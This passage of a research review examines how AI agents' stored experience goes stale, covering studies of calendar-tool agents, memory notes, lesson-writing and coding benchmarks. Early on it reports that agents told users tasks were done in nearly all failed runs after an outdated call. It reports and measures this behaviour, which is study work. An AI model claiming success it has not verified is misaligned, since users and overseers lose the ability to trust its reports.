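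The agents almost never told the user that anything was wrong. With complete documentation, they reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 405 of 438, and in only 12 did they tell the user that the change hadn't taken effect. Xu and colleagues identified these reports by searching for words such as "scheduled" and "done", so the counts may be slightly off. The agents based their reports on the service's "accepted" response, which they treated as proof that the participants were on the invitation. But the service returned that response to every call, right or wrong.

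### Conversations, notes and scripts

In the experiments so far, the final task came straight after the earlier one in the same conversation. To test other forms of memory, Xu and colleagues made the final task depend on the earlier one. The user would first say that two people were "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel, so an agent with no memory succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time.

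The agent kept its experience in one of four ways. The conversation could continue. The agent could write a memory file, which then appeared in a new session's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). The software could retrieve only the three entries from that file that best matched the request. Or the agent could save its notes together with a reusable script it had written and run in the earlier task.

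| Form of memory | Success, valid | Success, out of date | Searched documentation first, out of date | Old usage in the first call, out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 24% | 37% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 34% | 27% |
| Saved script and notes | 91% | 61% | 27% | 71% |

A change in conditions lowered results by 53 points in the conversation, 27 with a memory file, 20 with retrieved notes and 30 with a script (the valid column minus the out-of-date column). The memory file is the closest of these to the situation of an agent returning to a project in a later session, so the drop for such an agent is probably about half of what the conversation results suggest.

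Xu and colleagues didn't test why out-of-date notes do less damage. One possible reason is that agents may pay less attention to condensed notes than to full records. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full records of past tasks, short lessons drawn from such records, or both, and then tampered with each. Emptying the full records or swapping in irrelevant ones usually hurt performance. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text, or even strings of symbols, often made little difference. This pattern also appeared in newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

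That can't be the whole reason, because Xu and colleagues' agents clearly read their notes. When the agents had a memory file, the content of their first call, such as the participants, was right in 99% of runs. The lessons Zhao and colleagues tested were often vague advice, whereas these notes held facts the task required.

Gumaan found that models repeat a failed call mainly because its exact text is in the context, which suggests another explanation. Conversations and saved scripts both contain the old call word for word, and they had the highest rates of old usage. A note may only describe what the agent did. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, so the rest couldn't have passed it on.

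Agents with more experience did worse. After one earlier task in the conversation, they succeeded in 46% of final tasks with a changed service, compared with 33% after three earlier tasks and 26% after ten. Lookups fell from 4% to zero. Some of this reliance on experience is defensible, since ten successful calls are better evidence than one of how a service works. But those calls were made before the service changed, and for three of the five changes in this test, the current tool definition listed something different from what had worked earlier.

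### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Xu and colleagues then gave agents out-of-date experience in the conversation and tried to make them check the service. The table gives the success rate and the average number of model calls per task. When nothing had changed, agents needed about three calls.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Calls | Incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
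| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |

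The update notice, which gave the date of the change and pointed to the documentation, barely helped. It was in the tool descriptions, and it might have worked better beside the user's request. The full documentation raised success to 99% when it came with the request, but only to 55% in the tool descriptions and 54% in the system prompt. The notice's poor result therefore doesn't prove that agents ignore news of a change.

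The instruction did harm when it was in the system prompt. In the earlier task, 98% of agents read the documentation, but only 4% did in the final task, and they seem to have thought they had already done the reading. The earlier reading also left the old version's documentation in the conversation, which may be why use of the old form rose from 80% of first calls to 96%. When the same instruction was at the end of the final request, every agent searched.

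Even when nothing had changed, that instruction raised the average number of calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%. Suppose an unnoticed failure takes as much work as 50 model calls to find and fix. The instruction prevents about 54 failures in every 100 tasks after a change, so by the rule for checking earlier work, it is worthwhile if the chance of a change is above roughly 2%. With incomplete documentation, it prevents only about two failures in 100, and that threshold rises above 60%.

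Read-back works in both cases because it doesn't depend on anyone having documented the change. The booking agent would open the Lisbon appointment after saving it and compare the hour with the one the customer chose. Xu and colleagues say read-back takes more than twice the usual number of calls, but they compare agents correcting a mistake with agents that had none to correct. They don't report how many calls the instruction adds when the first call was right.

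Having the service return the stored record may be the best trade-off. Agents with valid experience needed 2.7 calls this way, slightly fewer than usual, so the check added no calls when nothing had changed. There were still 77 failures. In 59 of them, the agent received a record that showed the wrong result, such as an empty list of participants, and made no further change. The old call can't have kept these agents from looking for the contradicting evidence, because they received it without asking.

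Xu and colleagues tested only two additions to memory files. When the service changed, performance fell by 27 points with neither addition, by 20 when the file recorded the service's version, and by 10 when the current documentation was placed next to the file. Nobody has tested read-back with an agent that starts a new session and learns the old usage from notes.

### Histories written by researchers

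Many studies of agent memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the agent's earlier task with one they had written, in two versions. Both versions contained the correct call for the old service. One then read back the result, while the other ended with a short message that the job was done.

Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 46% of tasks when that experience was their own earlier task, 58% when it was a history written by researchers without a read-back step, and 88% when the written history included one. The agents had copied the researchers' procedure along with the call. After seeing a history with a read-back step, 84% read back their own result, compared with 30% after their own work. A study that used such a history would find that a change lowers the success rate by 11 points, but after the agent's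 own work it lowers it by 54. Careful researchers are likely to write careful histories and therefore overestimate how careful agents are.

The researchers' history differed from the agents' own in wording and procedure as well as in its real author, so the comparison can't show whether agents trust their own work more because it is theirs. The 84% figure shows how much difference procedure alone can make. Isolating the effect of authorship would require showing agents the same text under two names, or at least two records that follow the same steps.

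The version without read-back comes closer, but a gap of 12 points remains. Read-back can't explain the gap, since agents read back less often after this history (17%) than after their own work (30%). They must have used the old form less often after this history to begin with. Agents might have recognised their own style in the real history, as Khullar and colleagues suggest models do with patches, or the real history might have contained reasoning and repeated steps that made the old usage more prominent. Giving each agent a successful transcript from one of the other five models would help separate these explanations.

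### Stronger systems and stale evidence

None of the six models that Xu and colleagues tested in *Experience Rot* is among the strongest available. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on repository tasks in which something changes partway through. It also tested three of those six models, which solved between 19% and 24% of the tasks when nothing changed, compared with 67% for Astra.

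The benchmark saves an agent's complete state partway through a task and continues from it twice. In the Clean run nothing changes. In the Shifted run a colleague might edit the code, a tool might get a new interface, or the user might revise the goal. There are 120 scenarios in 12 families, with nine points in each at which the change can occur. If *C* and *S* are 1 when the Clean and Shifted runs succeed and 0 otherwise, and *P* is 1 when the agent had correctly finished before the change was due, then

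score = max(*C* × *S*, *P*).

The paired success rate averages these scores, weighting each family equally. An agent that hadn't finished early gets credit for handling a change well only if its Clean run also succeeded.

All 17 systems did worse after a change. Astra succeeded in 67.4% of Clean runs and 24.8% of Shifted ones, and its paired success rate was 20.3%. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 62.0%, 18.3% and 16.9%. More capable systems still have this problem, but these drops probably overstate it. Shifted runs had to pass additional checks, such as whether the agent had observed the new state before editing anything. Two runs from the same starting point can also differ by chance, and the design doesn't control for this.

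One family of scenarios tests how agents handle stale evidence, where a result describes an earlier state of the project and the agent must obtain a current one. Every system scored zero, but this doesn't establish that even the strongest systems act on out-of-date information. The paper describes two of the ten scenarios in detail, as attempted by GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, the Clean run failed too, so those pairs would have scored zero however well the agent had handled the stale evidence.

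Both descriptions show the agent failing to obtain the evidence that the benchmark required, but neither shows it believing a stale result. In the scikit-learn scenario, it switched the source of evidence back to the current version and made an edit that passed the task's tests, but it failed because it never fetched the evidence again and had changed files outside the permitted area. In the gRPC scenario, it edited the code and ran the available tests, but left the stale source in place.

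The benchmark also created the stale evidence itself, by redirecting a source of test results to an old copy, rather than using evidence the agent had produced. A change of tools or session is closer to experience rot because it invalidates the agent's own earlier calls. Every system scored zero on that family too, but both published scenarios again failed in the Clean run. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8% when a user had added code in the area the agent was about to edit, so strong systems can adapt to some changes.

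A smaller experiment within the benchmark bears more directly on the agent's own past. For five systems, Huang and colleagues first added a notice of the change, then a view of the current state, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. Deleting the conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five, up to 5.5 points. This is consistent with the idea that an agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls make it perform worse after a change. But the deletion also removed outdated tool results and file contents and shortened the context, so the gain may have little to do with who wrote the text. Judging by the published ranges, the five systems did not include any of the four strongest.

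## Conclusions that agents write into their own memory

The calendar agents mostly reused a call that had worked. Agents also store conclusions, such as which library a team has chosen or why a bug keeps coming back. The stored sentence often doesn't show a later session how the agent reached the conclusion.

Storing conclusions can keep later sessions from repeating mistakes. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built a small repository with two login modules that exported the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a later session had to choose a module to import. The recorded decision cut the repeated-mistake rate from 1.00 to 0.00 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in five runs each.

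A stronger model wouldn't have done better without the note, because the answer wasn't in the code. The scenario partly explains the size of the effect, though. Without the note, the models called the choice a tie and guessed. They were right less often than random guessing would have been, which is about half the time, so both apparently tended to pick the module that the team had rejected. Muku also supplied the decision, which was correct, whereas conclusions that an agent stores for itself may be wrong.

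### How a guess becomes a premise

Suppose the booking site's confirmation emails stop arriving because the site has reached its email provider's hourly sending limit. The agent restarts the mail queue at 14:52, and an email goes through at 15:00, when the limit resets. The agent writes in the conversation that a stalled queue was probably the cause.

At the end of the session, the agent condenses its work into a note: "Missing confirmations: mail queue stalls, restart it." The note omits the word "probably" and the evidence, which was a single email. A month later the emails stop again. A new session reads the note, restarts the queue, sees an email go through when the next hour begins, and records that the fix worked again. The memory file now has two entries in favour of the guess, although no session tested it. The second adds little support, because the agent restarted the queue only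 after reading the first and never tried waiting instead.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines the step at which uncertain claims get recorded as fact. Mem0, a memory system, uses a language model to extract facts from conversations. The researchers ran it with four models, and each removed the hedge from at least four of five uncertain claims. The extracting model wrote the memory, and a separate agent used it to decide whether someone had the access rights for a request.

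The agent acted on a claim marked with a word such as "reportedly" in its memory just as it acted on a flat statement. According to the paper, a store that kept the original wording did not create the same false confidence. A useful note may therefore need more than a hedge, such as details the next session can check ("Restarted queue 14:52, one email arrived 15:00").

### Errors that return in new rules

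A wrong note can mislead every session that reads it. It can also affect what an agent does, and the agent may then draw the same wrong conclusion from the record of its actions, even if the original note has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction" to distinguish it from direct reuse of the stored error.

The researchers gave agents text-based household tasks, online shopping tasks and school science experiments. The agents ran on three open models. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory from those attempts. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't trained on. Some agents stored full records of their attempts, some stored only rules and summaries drawn from those records, and some stored both.

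Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded in about 41% of tasks with no memory, 49.0% with rules, 49.3% with rules and records, and 53.5% with records alone. Agents with stored rules did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. But in seven of the nine they did worse than agents that kept only the records.

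Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence, stores only records. For each new task, it either shows the agent the most relevant records or has a model draw rules from them, and it deletes those rules when the task ends. It averaged 59.9%. The most direct test of stored rules compared this design with a version that kept the rules for later tasks.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Rules kept | Rules deleted after each task |
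|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the rules cancelled almost all the benefit of having a memory for Llama, while Qwen lost only 3 to 7 points. Storing the rules hurt performance in these settings, but the comparison doesn't show that errors passed from one rule to the next. The harm may have come from applying rules written for one task to other tasks they didn't suit.

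To test whether harmful rules lead to more harmful rules, the researchers flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it than on tasks where they hadn't. They then traced which older rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records behind each new rule. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if any of those older rules had been flagged, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points.

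This could happen even if no error is passed on. Agents often fail at difficult kinds of task, so a rule about one would get a flag, and so would later rules about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues call the result an association. They give no group sizes and had not rechecked the figures against the underlying logs.

A smaller experiment tested how much incorrect rules hurt an agent's performance. The agent, Qwen, attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps, using rules written by GPT-5.5 in a correct and an incorrect version. Qwen succeeded in 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. This is clearer evidence that correct rules help than that incorrect rules hurt, because the gap between no rules and incorrect rules is about one task.

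### Lessons from good and bad luck

An agent can report its experience accurately and still learn the wrong lesson, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such a failure affects the next decision, and published the analysis plan before collecting the data.

The study used 256 invented jobs, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that could do it. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, the better tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent picked one of the tools and it happened to succeed or fail. One of eleven models then wrote a lesson about that run, using the published instructions of a memory system called ReasoningBank.

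A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one stored item, then chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if the stored item was a lesson they had written, and in 0.4% if it was an irrelevant fact. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the session didn't already have.

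The failure itself might also make a model switch tools, so Nakayashiki calculated

(*F*(lesson) − *S*(lesson)) − (*F*(fact) − *S*(fact)),

where *F* and *S* are the rates of choosing the worse tool after the better one had failed or succeeded. This comes to (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 points.

The effect was a clear error only in the half of the jobs where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 4.2 points in those jobs. In the other half it was 18.1 points, but without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool was still broken.

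When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lessons had almost no effect (0.2 points). The difference may come from ReasoningBank's separate instruction to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" after failures, which encourages the model to recommend a change even when none is needed.

Nakayashiki printed three lessons that had changed a decision. Each sensibly recommended switching tools after an error within a run, but in the next session the model overlooked that condition and applied the advice to its first choice in a new run, before any error had occurred. How often this happened is unknown. Some of the effect may also come from repetition, since the lesson mentioned the failure a second time and no experimental condition repeated the failure without a lesson.

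Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, for the six models with a clear effect and for all eleven together.

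| Model | Original lesson | Lesson from single instruction | Lesson with added sentences | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
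| All eleven models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The single instruction helped most overall but did little for Mistral. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, so they had no error to fix. In one printed lesson, Opus wrote that about one failure in eight runs was normal for the tool.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored a stored, unexplained order to use the worse tool, following it in 0 and 4 of 1,024 cases respectively. Their own lessons still influenced both models. Authorship may not explain the difference, because the lessons differed from the order in much more than who wrote them. Having the models read each other's lessons would test whether authorship mattered, but each model read only its own.

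### Noticing that a memory has expired

A conclusion can also be right when the agent stores it and go out of date later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this when nobody announces the change. In its opening example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. Language models generated the conversations and experts reviewed them, so the outdated beliefs come from a fictional user's statements rather than an agent's conclusions.

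Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds. Another assumes that it does, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third asks for something that depends on the change but doesn't mention it, such as a plan for this week's commute. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the benchmark's two types of scenario.

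| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old belief | Answer depends on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, all released in spring 2026 or earlier. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but mostly went along with questions that took the belief for granted. A user who told the booking agent "Time zones are handled, so check the email template" would likewise be taking an outdated belief for granted.

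LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still answered 56.1% of the questions in that group incorrectly. When the newer statement arrived, LightMem found the conflicting older entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, makes that judgement when new information arrives. It marks old entries as outdated and searches for others that the change might affect. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the model still did worse than Gemini at acting on a change that the question didn't mention.

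Every STALE scenario contains a change, so a system would not score lower for wrongly discarding valid memories. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one example, a user accustomed to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to infer that the user has moved. A careful assistant might instead suspect that the user is on holiday, and ask.

### Which memories an agent checks

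The evidence in STALE is already in the conversation or the memory, whereas an agent with a memory file often has to look for it elsewhere. Nakayashiki (2026), who also wrote *Lessons from Luck*, limited this search in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. The study gave agents six one-line memories about a business, each linked to its source record, and let them open only two sources before choosing what to do. Nakayashiki wrote the memories, so the agents were relying on inherited notes rather than their own conclusions.

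In one experiment, an agent's memory included the conclusion that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the business must not use it again. A newer record withdrew the ban, and an agent that opened the memory's source would see that record too. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the source in 20.1% of runs, compared with 66.9% when the memory left out both the poor result and the ban. The models may have seen less need to check a memory that already contained a conclusion, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

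When the ban was out of date, the agents still followed it in 77.3% of runs. But all 32 agents that chose to open the source followed the newer record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show agents the relevant source, the number of decisions that agreed with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten more models, mostly from other developers, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

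A further experiment varied how many of the six sources agents could open.

| Sources the agent could open | Opened the source of the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents therefore gave checking the ban a low priority rather than refusing to do it, which mattered only when checks were scarce. This wasn't necessarily a poor choice, because the agents couldn't see which memory was out of date, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim that it was irrational. Under the rule for checking earlier work, however, *L* is large when a ban rules out the option the agent would otherwise take, because an error there changes the decision.

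A one-sentence instruction based on this asked agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options, without naming the memory that mattered. In a version with three such memories, one of them outdated, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. The outdated memory happened to be a ban on the most tempting option, so the instruction might waste checks in a project where the outdated memory is of another kind.

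Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't measurably help. Agents opened the relevant source 4 points less often, with a margin of error from 11 points less to 3 points more. The dates showed that three of the six sources had changed, but not which change affected the decision. A related paper, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), reports that naming the record to check affects agents differently from giving a reason that identifies it, even when both lead to the same record.

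### Raw records, filters and retired decisions

A link to a source protects an agent only if the agent follows it. Storing raw records gives the agent the evidence directly, and Wang and colleagues' results favour this approach. Anti-Persistence, their design that stores raw records, also needed the fewest model calls per task on average of the four memory designs they compared, even counting the calls that wrote temporary rules.

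This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that agents copied outdated calls more often from full conversations than from notes, because the calendar service in that study had changed, while the rules of Wang and colleagues' tasks stayed the same. Raw records protect against a faulty conclusion, but they also preserve every outdated detail for the agent to copy. A project with both problems might need records labeled with dates and versions.

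Filtering the conclusions that agents store has given mixed results. On the shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 approve each new rule before it was stored, which raised Qwen's success with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers report no margins of error for these figures. Another system, which regularly deleted the rules with the worst success records, did better than plain rule storage in one of six settings and worse in four, though it also differed from plain storage in other ways.

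Deleting an outdated decision also removes the explanation of why the code once looked as it did. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory tool for coding agents that keeps every entry but lets a new decision be marked as replacing an earlier one. The tool then leaves the replaced decision out of the summary that agents read. Developers and agents can both write entries, and the log doesn't record which of them wrote each one.

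Someone has to write the link, however, and this rarely happened in Malo and Qiu's own projects. For three months, only the tool's technical definition described the feature, and 9 of 390 decisions named an earlier decision. After the researchers described the feature in the agents' instructions, 4 of 119 did. Malo and Qiu don't know how many decisions reversed an earlier one, so they can't tell from these counts how many links were missing. They also haven't tested whether the tool prevents repeated mistakes.

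A system can also retire old values automatically. Malo and Qiu cite a test of one such system, MemStrata, on 130 changes from real software fixes. When a model had to give an answer, ordinary retrieval supplied the outdated value in 36% to 38% of cases, while MemStrata almost never did. They also cite a study in which none of five memory systems excluded revoked facts from retrieval by default. Their own tool had the same fault until a recent version.

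Retirement can't help with the mail-queue note until someone discovers the hourly limit. An agent might discover it from raw records, which would show that the emails resumed at the start of an hour both times. The note "restart it" leaves out the times, so a later session would have no reason to suspect anything but the queue.

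## Coding agents that build on their own earlier code

The mail-queue note misled later sessions because it left out what the agent had seen. Code also leaves out the agent's reasons, but it contains every design decision the agent made, and the next session must either build on those decisions or undo them.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, an agent writes a small program from a specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its existing files, but not the conversation in which it wrote them. This is close to what happens when an agent returns to a project in a new session.

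The specifications describe only what the program's user would see, such as commands and output, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests or their results. In the booking example, a customer's report contradicted the agent's note. A SlopCodeBench agent gets no such report, so leaving an old bug in place isn't evidence of self-anchoring. But each new specification gives the agent evidence about whether its old design still suits the program.

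### A search tool that outgrows its first design

In one problem, the agent must write a tool that searches source code. The first specification covers only Python files and two kinds of rule, one for fixed text and one for regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds rules that match the structure of the code, with placeholders such as $X that each stand for one code element. If a placeholder appears twice in a rule, both places must match the same text. The fourth specification adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

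The third step is the hardest because a tool built around text patterns doesn't represent code structure. An agent that wrote such a tool must add a parser for each language or redesign the program. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program also has to rewrite that logic at the second and fifth steps.

In the first version of their paper, Orlanski and colleagues described how seven setups handled this problem. All seven passed every test at the first two checkpoints, although some had built a general way to add new kinds of rule and others had hardcoded the existing ones. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Spark passed 23 and failed all six tests of the core features. By the fifth checkpoint, their failures had risen from 21 to 40.

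The researchers present this as a case of early decisions compounding, but the result doesn't rule out that the two weakest models would have failed to write a structural matcher even in an empty project.

### Structural erosion

In one finished search tool, a single function had grown to 117 lines, with a branch for every kind of rule. Orlanski and colleagues measure this pattern as structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complex. They start from cyclomatic complexity (*CC*), which counts the independent routes through a function. It is 1 for a function with no decisions and rises by one with each "if" or loop. Each function *f* then gets a mass based on its complexity and its number of source lines:

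mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

erosion = (total mass of functions with *CC* above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a search tool has three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matches | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Load rules | 5 | 36 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Print a match | 2 | 25 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120/160, or 75%. A new kind of rule now requires eight more decisions. If the agent adds them to the first function, the function grows to 144 lines, its mass becomes 20 × 12 = 240, and erosion rises to 240/280, or 86%. If the agent instead puts them in a new 49-line function with a complexity of 9, that function's mass is 63 and erosion falls to 120/223, or 54%, even though both versions could behave identically.

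The cutoff can cause large jumps in erosion. If the first function had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, erosion would be zero, and one more decision would raise it to 73%. Orlanski and colleagues tried cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12 and got similar results with each.

Erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly predicted the cost of that checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Erosion therefore describes how agents write code, but these results don't show that it makes later work fail.

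### How the programs changed

The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. So in about half of the cases where it met all the new requirements, the program still failed an older one, either because the agent had never fixed an old error or because it had broken something that used to work.

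Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these runs with the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. Agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects where they could measure it, and by about 0.5 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with 2.6 for agents.

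The rates are only roughly comparable, because a human "checkpoint" is one of up to 30 commits sampled from a project's history, while an agent's is a whole new feature. The human projects were also older, did different things and often had many contributors. The researchers acknowledged in the first version that the baseline is not matched. A person extending the agents' programs from the same specifications might have added branches to the same functions too.

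Prompts asking for better code improved the initial code, but it then declined about as fast as it did without them. One prompt, "anti-slop", warned against patterns such as long chains of conditions and oversized functions. Another, "plan-first", told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor (restructure the code without changing what it does). In the body of their revised paper, Orlanski and colleagues report that the prompts reduced initial verbosity by up to 34.8% and initial erosion by up to 62.3%. The abstract gives a reduction of up to a third for both, which matches only the verbosity figure. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

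Newer models have improved little on this benchmark. On the leaderboard in *Software Engineering*, published by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of checkpoints at a very high effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 14.3%. GPT-5.5 also scored 14.3% in an earlier edition, slightly below its score in the paper, so Astra passed four more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5 did.

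The newer models don't write less eroded code either. Astra's average erosion was 0.56 at that setting and 0.70 at medium effort, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Small differences mean little because the entries differ in effort setting and software version.

### Whether small edits show deference

As the problems went on, agents changed fewer lines relative to the size of their code, from an average of 97.4% in the early checkpoints to 29.5% in the late ones. This could mean that agents increasingly treated their old code as settled.

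But the fall may mostly reflect the program's growing size. Adding 300 lines changes a 300-line program by 100% but a 1,000-line program by only 30%. An agent that added the same amount of code at every checkpoint and never changed an old line would produce much the same trend. A more informative measure would count the old lines the agent rewrote or deleted when the new specification made them unsuitable.

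Caution would also lead to small edits, because the agents had no test suite to show whether a rewrite had broken an earlier feature. Under the rule for checking earlier work, they should redesign only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Most of the benefit of a cleaner design comes at later checkpoints, and none of the three prompts mentions later checkpoints. The first specification of the search tool even lists Python as the only supported language, so an agent that hardcoded Python was following its instructions.

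Saving money is a weaker explanation. The researchers limited each checkpoint to two hours but set no spending limit, and the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from first to last, though some of that increase probably came from agents reading a larger program.

The wording of the task may matter more. The standard prompt requires a program that fully meets the specification. It also includes the sentence "That is all you need to do." The anti-slop prompt directs a returning agent to focus only on the new features, which discourages a redesign. The plan-first prompt includes a general instruction to refactor, but in the first version's tests on GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, the code still got worse at about the same rate.

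Agents also made large changes to old code that still worked. In the program whose main function grew to 240 lines, Claude Opus 4.7 first used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint it had removed the library and written its own loop, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The library was a good choice, and replacing it made the code worse. An agent that deferred more to its earlier work would have kept the library.

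Specific feedback had a larger effect than general advice. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports that named their overly complex functions. On SlopCodeBench they edited 87% to 94% of the functions named, and erosion stayed at or below 2.2% at every checkpoint. The agents were evidently willing to change their own code once told of a problem in it. Some of those functions may have been new, though, and editing a function written a few minutes earlier is weak evidence of how an agent treats work from a previous session.

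In the same study, many failures came from misread specifications and missed edge cases in code that was already simple and had passed the agent's own tests, so simpler code is not necessarily correct.

So the small edits are consistent with deference but don't establish it. An agent might put every new branch into the largest existing function because that is how it writes code, even in someone else's program.

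### Starting from a reference solution

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent's own code is a burden, because it compares that code with a working alternative. The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all. In each round, a simulated user asks for something new, corrects earlier behaviour or reverses an earlier decision. In one task, the user first has the agent store checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) in a field named "blake2b", then replaces that field with two others five rounds later.

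The researchers tested 13 agents in two ways. In the multi-round test, the agent works through all the rounds in one session, building on its own code with the whole conversation in context. In the single-round test, the agent starts from the researchers' reference solution for all earlier rounds and does only the next one. Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher in the single-round test.

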